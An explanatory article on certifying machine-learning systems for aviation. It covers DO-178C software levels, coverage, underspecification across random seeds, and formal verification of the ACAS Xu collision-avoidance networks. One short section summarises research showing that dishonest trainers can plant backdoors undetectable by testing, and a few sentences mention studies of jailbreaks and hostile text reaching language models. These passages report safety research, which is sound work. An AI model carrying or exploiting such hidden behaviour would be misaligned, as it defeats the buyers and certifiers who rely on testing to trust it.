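# Certifying machine-learning systems for field use

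## What certification asks of software, and what changes when software is learned

Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. In civil aviation the authority is a government regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer applies for approval and supplies the evidence. The airline that buys the aircraft and the crews that operate it usually don't see that evidence. Armed forces often hold several of these roles at once, since one defence ministry may write the requirements, pay for the system, approve it and deploy it. Engineers call the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system its assurance, and most certification work is producing and checking it.

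The checking has two parts, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. A camera system that reads airport signs could pass every test of a requirement that mentions only fair weather, and still fail in snow. Its developers would have verified it properly, but their validation should have caught that the requirement left out snow. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on aircraft systems, says the developer should do both, by validating that the requirements are complete and correct and verifying that the design meets them.

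### Severity and failure rates

Engineers start with the aircraft, listing the ways each function can fail and grading each failure by its effects. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A hazardous failure could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, or overload the crew so badly that they become unreliable. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work, and may injure someone.

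The FAA gives an average probability per flight hour that failures of each severity should not exceed: on the order of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The catastrophic limit is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Meeting the limit is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it treats the probability calculation as a supplement to engineering judgment.

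*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that engineers allocate these targets only to hardware, and that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a programming error is there from the first day and does damage whenever particular inputs arrive. Developers of simple systems could once find such errors by exhaustive testing, but a complex, integrated system has too many states to list or needs too many tests to run. Regulators therefore accept rigorous development as a substitute, and they require more rigour as the possible harm grows.

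### From requirement to line of code

The rules for this rigour are in DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe completed in 2011 and that American and European regulators accept. It sits below two broader guidelines, one for safety assessment and one for developing whole systems. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) traces how the results of each feed into the next. Before programming starts, the safety assessment assigns the software a level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would have no effect on safety.

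The required assurance level depends on how a system is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions of a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. A version that only shows the signs to the pilots can be Level D. One that triggers a cockpit warning or the brakes needs Level C, and one that steers an aircraft taxiing by itself needs Level B or A.

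Under DO-178C, the developer writes high-level requirements, divides them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then writes the code. The developer also documents links from each requirement to its code and tests, and from each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. For example, a requirement might be to alert the crew when a No Entry sign is ahead and the aircraft is moving. The programmer implements this as one "if" statement with two conditions, which a reviewer can find in the code.

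The developer derives tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures how much of the code they exercised, which is called structural coverage. Statement coverage means every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage means every decision, such as the "if" above, came out both true and false. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes three tests: sign and moving, sign and stationary, no sign and moving. Code that no test reaches points to a gap in the tests or the requirements, or to a function that nobody asked for. The table lists the coverage required at each level, taken from Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, alongside the failure-rate targets and the number of objectives a developer must satisfy.

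| Worst failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Statement, decision, modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Statement, decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | None |

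### A program fitted to examples

Researchers have long practised on programs that read a single handwritten digit, using a collection called MNIST with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 784 grey values. A neural network multiplies these values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats the same arithmetic through several layers to produce ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

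The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. During training, an algorithm runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the training data. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The developer then freezes the weights and runs the test set, the 10,000 images kept out of training. A network that misread 100 of them would have an estimated error rate of 1 percent.

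What kind of number is that 1 percent? Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model as a sum over all possible inputs:

probability of failure = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the model gives an incorrect response to input x and 0 if it does not, and Pr(x) is the probability that x turns up in use. A frozen network that misreads an image will misread it every time. Chance enters only through the inputs, so the error rate describes a network together with the stream of images it receives. If the digit reader is used in a country where people cross their sevens, the 1 percent may no longer hold, even though the network's weights are unchanged. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data the model receives in use. It is why an approval has to state an operating domain, the conditions in which the system may be used.

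*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks violate an assumption behind traceability, that the same input always produces the same output. Language models that pick their words partly at random do violate it, but by Pai's definition a frozen classifier does not. The paper is more convincing when it quotes an earlier European report's description of the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic."

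Freezing a model also gives the regulator a fixed version to approve. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separated learned systems, whose training ended before approval, from learning systems, which keep changing from data after they enter service. The developer of a learned system can put each new version through assurance before release. For a learning system, the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The agency gave that problem a lower priority and expected it to stay at the research stage for more than three years.

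### Where the old method breaks

In April 2021, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International gave an early official account of the gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. Slides that the committee showed the FAA four years later, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain that data replace engineering knowledge as the source of the design, that people cannot directly understand the resulting model, and that nobody can trace its low-level design to its intended functions. The FAA roadmap similarly concluded that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, but a learned system has no such designer.

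Requirements are the first thing to change. For their sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the datasets as high-level requirements, because the data directly define what the network does. They then wrote requirements for the data: images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day (morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night), and within set ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. Together, these conditions give 1,296 combinations. The team tagged each image with the conditions it shows, which restored a kind of traceability between the written requirements and the images. A reviewer can use the tags to count the snow images, but not to establish that they show the sort of snow that hides a sign. The images also came from flight simulators, so when one of the team's two networks reached an average precision of 100 percent on its test set, that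 result was for simulated airports.

The designer of a neural network cannot derive its thousands of weights from a higher-level requirement or trace them back to one. In the words of the FAA, "those links are broken". Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found a way to meet DO-178C's objectives at Level D despite this. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. Its arithmetic is simple enough to program directly, so the code can be traced to the network. The network itself cannot be traced to anything above it, but DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, and every objective that does apply can be met. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works because Level D does not require examining the inside of the program, so it offers little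 help at Level C and above.

At least one company has taken a network through FAA review at that level. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the agency a paper on the network's design and operating domain, how its training data was collected and curated, how it was trained, and how it performed in tests. For this function, the company and the agency then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

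Structural coverage fails differently, because a network can meet it with very few tests. A digit reader performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every image. Only the numbers differ, and coverage does not measure them. In the experiments in *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of fifteen networks, three of them digit readers. Bezzecchi and colleagues say a single test case is enough, so an airborne network could meet the coverage rule for Level C after processing one photograph.

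*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons, the network's individual units, instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if at least one input drives its output above a threshold. By this measure, the same ten inputs covered between 26 and 33 percent of the digit readers and as little as 0.3 percent of a larger image network. Neuron coverage varies with the tests, but later work gives little reason to trust it as evidence of safety. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) included a small trial of a variant modelled on aviation's strictest coverage rule, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images on one network. Test sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of inputs designed to cause errors (a correlation of −0.54), and five other coverage measures also failed to show a positive link. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*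 (2024) raises the more basic objection that a test set may score well on neuron coverage simply because it shares the biases of the training set. If neither set contains night scenes, the network will have no neurons trained to respond to them, so their absence from the tests will not lower the score.

Losing coverage also means losing the main check for functions that the requirements don't call for. The FAA uses the term "innocuity" to mean that a system's unrequired parts do no unacceptable harm, and calls assuring it the largest challenge for AI.

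Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and a numerical failure target for learned software, a combination they never required of ordinary software. The worked example is another sign reader, which warns pilots who are about to enter a prohibited area. Losing the warning counts as only a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The engineers divide that allowance among the parts and assume two signs on an average flight, so the probability that the learned component misses a sign must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

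The standard meant to fill the gap, the committee's successor document ED-324, has been delayed. Its target date was June 2026 when the committee briefed the FAA in August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. According to the SAE International and EUROCAE slides, the first issue covers only systems trained on labelled examples, and nothing above Level C.

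### Access and expertise

The delay stems from a disagreement about what a certifier should look at. The draft follows the European idea of learning assurance, which relies on evidence about how the developer managed the data and trained and tested the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that this puts too much weight on the process and too little on the model that flies. It wants measurements of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, along with evidence that the data cover the whole operating domain. A certifier would need different kinds of access for each approach.

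With black-box access, a certifier can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. That is enough to estimate an error rate on inputs the certifier chooses. The FAA has proposed an industry standard for black-box validation of learned systems for which this strategy is adequate.

White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights and internal computation. Neuron coverage and formal verification both require it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated range. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls the need for white-box access an insurmountable barrier for proprietary commercial models, whose makers mostly offer only black-box access.

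Data access means being able to inspect the training data and the records of how the developer collected and used them. Without it, a certifier can hardly tell whether test images leaked into training, or whether the data include any signs photographed at night. The Collins paper described its training data, which is useful, but less so than letting the regulator examine the data.

Certification also requires expertise. Certifiers of conventional software need to read requirements and code, and regulators have employed people with those skills for decades. For machine learning, the FAA admitted that it "cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience"; it had hired a chief scientific adviser and several certification specialists with a background in AI, and planned to train the rest of its staff. Hiring specialists does not remove the difficulty, because the same roadmap describes training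 datasets and weights as often inscrutable to human review. A regulator could have all the weights and training images and still not know how to use them. An airport engineer who knows nothing about neural networks but has worked through twenty winters could choose photographs that make a sign reader fail, even with only black-box access.

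## Models that pass the same tests and behave differently in use

Developers usually offer a network's test-set score as the main evidence that it works, so two networks with the same score look interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested whether they are by training the same network many times on the same data and comparing the copies.

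The copies differ because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random number generator makes these choices, starting from a number called the random seed. With a different seed, the same program and data produce a network with different weights. The team calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on a test set from the same source as the training data. A good score on such a test therefore does not determine which of these models the developer gets.

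### Fifty copies of one classifier

In the best-known experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, they averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then gave them a stress test, a test set that differs from the training data in some chosen way. This one used the same photographs, artificially degraded, for example by blurring or reduced contrast. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

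The average fell because of distribution shift, which a developer might have expected. The ordinary test could not have predicted the spread. Chance explains little of the spread, because with 50,000 photographs in the test, chance errors would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

The medical experiments followed the same plan. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on the usual test images, but their performance varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The team also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records by altering the recorded times of day and the mix of laboratory tests, which reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. The number of predictions that flipped after these changes depended on the random seed.

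In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on medical images, on a larger scale and without a stress test. For each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of these 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Even so, copies disagreed about individual images, so some patients' diagnoses would depend on which copy the hospital used. Copies of one design disagreed on 1.2 percent of the blood-cell images, and copies of another disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images.

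The ultrasound result partly reflects a weak test. The dataset is so small that copies of a third design counted as statistically equal even when their accuracy differed by up to 16 points. But certifiers of specialised systems will often have small test sets too.

### Why the test set cannot choose

Suppose a developer wants a camera system that warns of vehicles on a runway. One evening a crew parks a truck on the runway and takes 500 photographs, with the runway lights on. Another 500 photographs show the empty runway at noon, with the lights off. To keep the arithmetic small, reduce each photograph to two numbers: v is 1 if it shows a vehicle, and b is 1 if the lights in the background are on. Otherwise they are 0. The model computes

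score = w₁ × v + w₂ × b

and gives a warning if the score is above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ until the score is 1 for every photograph with a truck and 0 for every one without.

In these photographs v and b are always equal, so the score depends only on the sum of the weights, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Each training step also changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at its random starting value. With one seed, the weights might start at 0.3 and −0.1 and end at 0.7 and 0.3, while another seed might take them from −0.2 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8.

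| Photograph | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, lights on | 1.0, warning | 1.0, warning |
| Empty runway, lights off | 0, no warning | 0, no warning |
| Truck, lights off | 0.7, warning | 0.2, truck missed |
| Empty runway, lights on | 0.3, no warning | 0.8, false warning |

If the test set consists of 200 more photographs from the same two sessions, both models score 100 percent. They would also score 100 percent on 200,000, because every photograph from those sessions pairs the truck with the lights, as the training data do.

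The model with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has learned a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in the data for a reason that will not hold in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real example, a skin-lesion classifier that responded to the ink marks surgeons draw beside suspicious lesions. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for general readers, distinguishes underspecification from better-known faults such as poorly curated data. Even when developers deal with those faults, behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next.

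In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the random choices one at a time, in pools of 100 models, to see which mattered most. Changing the starting weights often produced more disagreement on individual inputs than changing the order of the data, as one would expect from the runway example. For inputs on which two models agreed, the team used four methods to estimate which features each answer depended on. Models with similar accuracy often gave the same answer based on different features. The team acknowledges that these estimates do not prove how a model works inside.

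Removing the effect of randomness in training can make models agree without making them correct. In the runway example, the developer could add a small penalty for large weights, which would bring both weights to almost exactly 0.5 in every run. The copies would then agree, but they would all miss a truck when the lights are off, since its score would not exceed 0.5. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* studies when independently trained models will give similar answers on most inputs. Such agreement is useful, but it can also come from a shortcut that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies misread in the same way.

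### How much of the difference is real

The strongest qualification comes from Jordan (2023), who trained a small image classifier 60,000 times for *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and some runs scored above 95. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy on new images from the same source varied with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so most of the visible difference in test scores came from the limited size of the test set.

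For a classifier with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simple approximation for the spread in test scores between runs:

variance of the test error ≈ average error rate ÷ (2 × number of test examples)

One estimate of how much test scores vary between training runs assumes that the runs have nearly equal true accuracy, and that among images that, say, 30 percent of the runs label "truck", about 30 percent do show trucks. For a runway system with a 2 percent error rate and 1,000 test photographs, the estimated standard deviation between runs would be about 0.3 percentage points. A certifier should therefore not prefer a version that scores 98.3 percent to one that scores 98.0.

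Jordan's result eases the worry that some seeds produce much worse models for ordinary use, but it doesn't help anyone use the test set to choose between models that fail in different places. The result is also less reassuring under distribution shift. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A batch of 50 such networks would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. This is far less than the spread D'Amour's team saw on pixelated photographs, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of shift.

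Seed variation also affects a buyer choosing between two suppliers. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons of medical-imaging models whose scores vary by about 1 point with the seed. A lead of about 1 point was very likely to be false whatever the size of the test set, and only leads of more than 3 points were safe. These results are probably too pessimistic, because the 1-point figure came from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases. By Jordan's argument, much of the variation in such studies is noise from the small test set, which the simulation had already counted separately. The team expects the variation to shrink on larger test sets.

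The random seed used in training can greatly affect how often formal verification succeeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read digits, varying only the seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they then tried to prove on 100 images that changing every pixel by up to a small fixed amount could not alter the answer. At one setting, the proof succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

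Some of that spread may come from the proof software, which had five minutes per image. It can fail to find a proof because the network is fragile or because time ran out. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network with a new seed has to prove everything again, even if the data is the same.

The same problem appears in language models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models with the same data and safety training failed on noticeably different adversarial prompts when their initial training used different seeds. Larger models may behave more alike on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training,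 while those of smaller models never did. But agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and certifiers usually worry about the rare cases.

### Looking for the cue in the data

A certifier with only black-box access to the runway system could find the shortcut with a single photograph of a truck with the lights off. But first someone has to suspect the lights. With data access, the suspicion can come from a simple count:

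| | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 500 | 0 |
| No truck | 0 | 500 |

The two zeros show which photographs are missing. The certifier can ask the developer to take them, then use some for training and keep the rest for the test. The certifier doesn't need to understand neural networks to do this, but it helps to know how an airport operates its lights. Language researchers have used the same approach. They noticed that in many training examples, two sentences that share most of their words also agree in meaning, so they built tests from pairs that share words but disagree. D'Amour and colleagues used tests of this kind and again found that copies of a model with similar scores on ordinary tests scored differently on these.

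White-box access would help less than one might expect. In the two-weight model, anyone can see that the lights carry a weight of 0.8, but a real network has no weight labelled "lights", so reading its weights does not directly show how much it relies on the lights.

The count works only for cues that someone has thought to record. The tags on the airport sign reader's images already allowed 1,296 combinations, and twenty more yes-or-no tags would multiply that number by about a million. Most combinations would have no images, and the reviewer could not tell which of the missing combinations matter.

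Many possible cues have no name. Even an image as small as the handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a network could compare the brightness of the two pixels in any pair. Suppose the data include only ten photographs taken at night. If the results of these comparisons were coin tosses, each comparison would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the right label in all ten photographs, so about 300 would match by coincidence. A network could learn any of these, and no reviewer would list them. More photographs would get rid of the coincidences but not of cues that have a cause, such as a scratched lens on the camera that took all the truck pictures.

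D'Amour's team could also run the training again, which a certifier normally cannot do. Someone who receives a single finished network can inspect its weights and all its data without learning how differently other networks from the same training process would have behaved. An authority could ask the developer for several versions trained from different seeds and look for inputs on which they disagree. This would take little compute for a small airborne network, but each extra version of a large language model could take as much as the original.

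### Would better stress tests solve it?

Developers can reasonably reply that this is an argument for better tests. Stress tests exposed the differences, and anyone who can name a condition can test for it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the data equally well, which in the runway example is one photograph.

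A developer could also train 50 copies and field the one that does best under stress. Jordan's results support this up to a point, since differences under distribution shift are less likely to be luck. But a stress test used to pick the winner has become part of development, so the certifier needs a fresh one. When Le and Cao repeated their experiment with networks that look for frost in photographs of Mars, they counted the proofs each network obtained on two separate sets of 50 images. At some settings the two counts were only weakly correlated, with correlations as low as 0.31, so a network that stood out on one set might be unremarkable on the other.

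The larger difficulty is knowing what to test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared how often language models fail when hostile text reaches them by different routes. Only two models met a 10 percent limit on failures on the route used as the standard test, and both exceeded it on another route. In medicine, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranked groups of patients by how much different models disagreed about them. The ranking from one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.032) with the ranking from another. A hospital that used such a ranking to decide which patients needed extra testing could easily choose the wrong ones.

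Better stress tests solve part of the problem. They turn an unstated expectation, such as "works with the lights off", into a requirement that a developer can meet and a certifier can check. Such tests may be enough for a camera that reads standard signs at a few known airports, but they are much less convincing for a system that must work almost anywhere, or against an opponent who chooses the conditions, as in military target recognition. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests matched to the intended use, but they also consider it a major challenge to design tests that cover the possible failures.

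Other remedies reduce the dependence on one arbitrary model. Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several copies together and sending a case to a human expert when the copies disagree. They also found that copies of a larger network agreed more often where the larger size improved accuracy. On breast ultrasound, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 percent, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Neither remedy catches an error that every copy makes. To address such errors, developers can build known requirements into the training, for example that a predicted cancer risk must never fall when a tumour marker rises. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, calls for methods that reduce underspecification where a model fails to behave in ways essential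 to its use. These methods also depend on an expert who can specify the essential behaviour.

### When the trainer is dishonest

The cases so far involve honest developers and accidental shortcuts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find, and that for certain simple kinds of model even full access to the weights and training data does not help. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the second result to a class of deep networks. These networks have a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs within set limits, and later layers that cannot greatly stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

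Neither result shows that real suppliers do this, or that every hidden behaviour is undetectable. But a buyer who has reason to distrust the trainer cannot rule out hidden behaviour by testing the finished model, however good the tests are. The buyer needs evidence about the training, so some researchers are working on ways for a developer to prove what data a model was trained on.

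## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

One of the best-known trials of formal verification used ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table computed in advance. To build the table, engineers modelled how two aircraft move during an encounter, and a computer worked out the advice that best reduces the risk of collision without raising needless alarms. ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that its table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being thinned by a factor of about 180, while the latest version of one common flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

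Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early prototype that needs less than 3 megabytes. It describes an encounter by seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
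- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers with 300 units in total, and produces a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

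The table gives the correct advice at every point of a grid, so a developer can check the network's answer at each one. The runway camera's certifier had no such list of right answers. Real encounters fall between the grid points, though, where the network could be wrong even if it is right at every grid point nearby. Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations can show that a network has no inputs that produce wrong advice, because its inputs vary continuously.

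### A proof about two units

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two units, and adds their outputs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The developer wants to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum is at most 2, a correct bound but too weak to prove the property. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1, so they can never both be 1 at once.

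Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

Every x belongs to one of these cases, so the property holds. Each case has no ReLUs left, only linear arithmetic, which computers can do quickly.

Verification is difficult because each added unit can double the number of cases. Suppose the example also had a second input w and a unit that computes ReLU(w). The sign of x does not determine the sign of w, so each of the two cases would split again, making four. In general, n units can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations never occur (no x makes both of the original units in the example positive), but the verifier has to find out which. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete,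 so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. To prove that a network has a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

The method represents each unit by two variables, its value before ReLU and its value after. It first finds values that satisfy the linear equations and limits, without requiring them to follow the ReLU rule. It then repairs the units that break the rule, though a repair may make the values violate the equations again. It splits a unit into a positive and a negative case only when that unit has needed five repairs.

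Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-unit network, by asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every variable at zero:

| Step | x | First unit, before and after ReLU | Second unit, before and after ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower limit, and the first unit's output to match | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
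| Repair the first unit | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct x and the second unit to fit the equations | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |

Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the search found it without splitting. If the question is instead whether y can exceed 1, the repairs can never succeed, because no such x exists. The method eventually splits a unit and finds a contradiction in both cases, which proves that y cannot exceed 1.

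Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs. If the limits show that a unit's input is always positive, that unit needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. The team compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, allowing four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, and the best of the other solvers answered three.

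### What the team proved

The team then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all 45 and some on only one. The times in the table are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
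| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished | – |
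| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to reflect a fault in the requirement. They were acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The other refuted property, property 8, exposed a real error in the network, whose advice for one input differed from the table's. Signs of this error had already appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network and would then have to prove its other properties again.

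The proofs are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. If they were at the same height, they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. The property also allows a turn in either direction. It is a useful check that the network advises a turn in an obvious emergency, but it does not show that following the advice would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

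Proofs over wider input ranges also take longer. The team checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the network's advice in five arbitrary encounters. In one encounter, it took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. In another, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter the advice.

### How far verifiers reach now

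Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The questions covered the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. In 2017, the finished runs took about ten days in total. The 2026 limit was 116 seconds per question, and PyRAT, a French verifier, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

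Faster hardware accounts for some of this, since most of the 2026 tools ran on machines with graphics processors. Better bounds account for much of the rest. The leading tools bound each unit with sloping lines instead of a fixed range. In the two-unit example, for x between −1 and 1:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x) ÷ 2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x) ÷ 2

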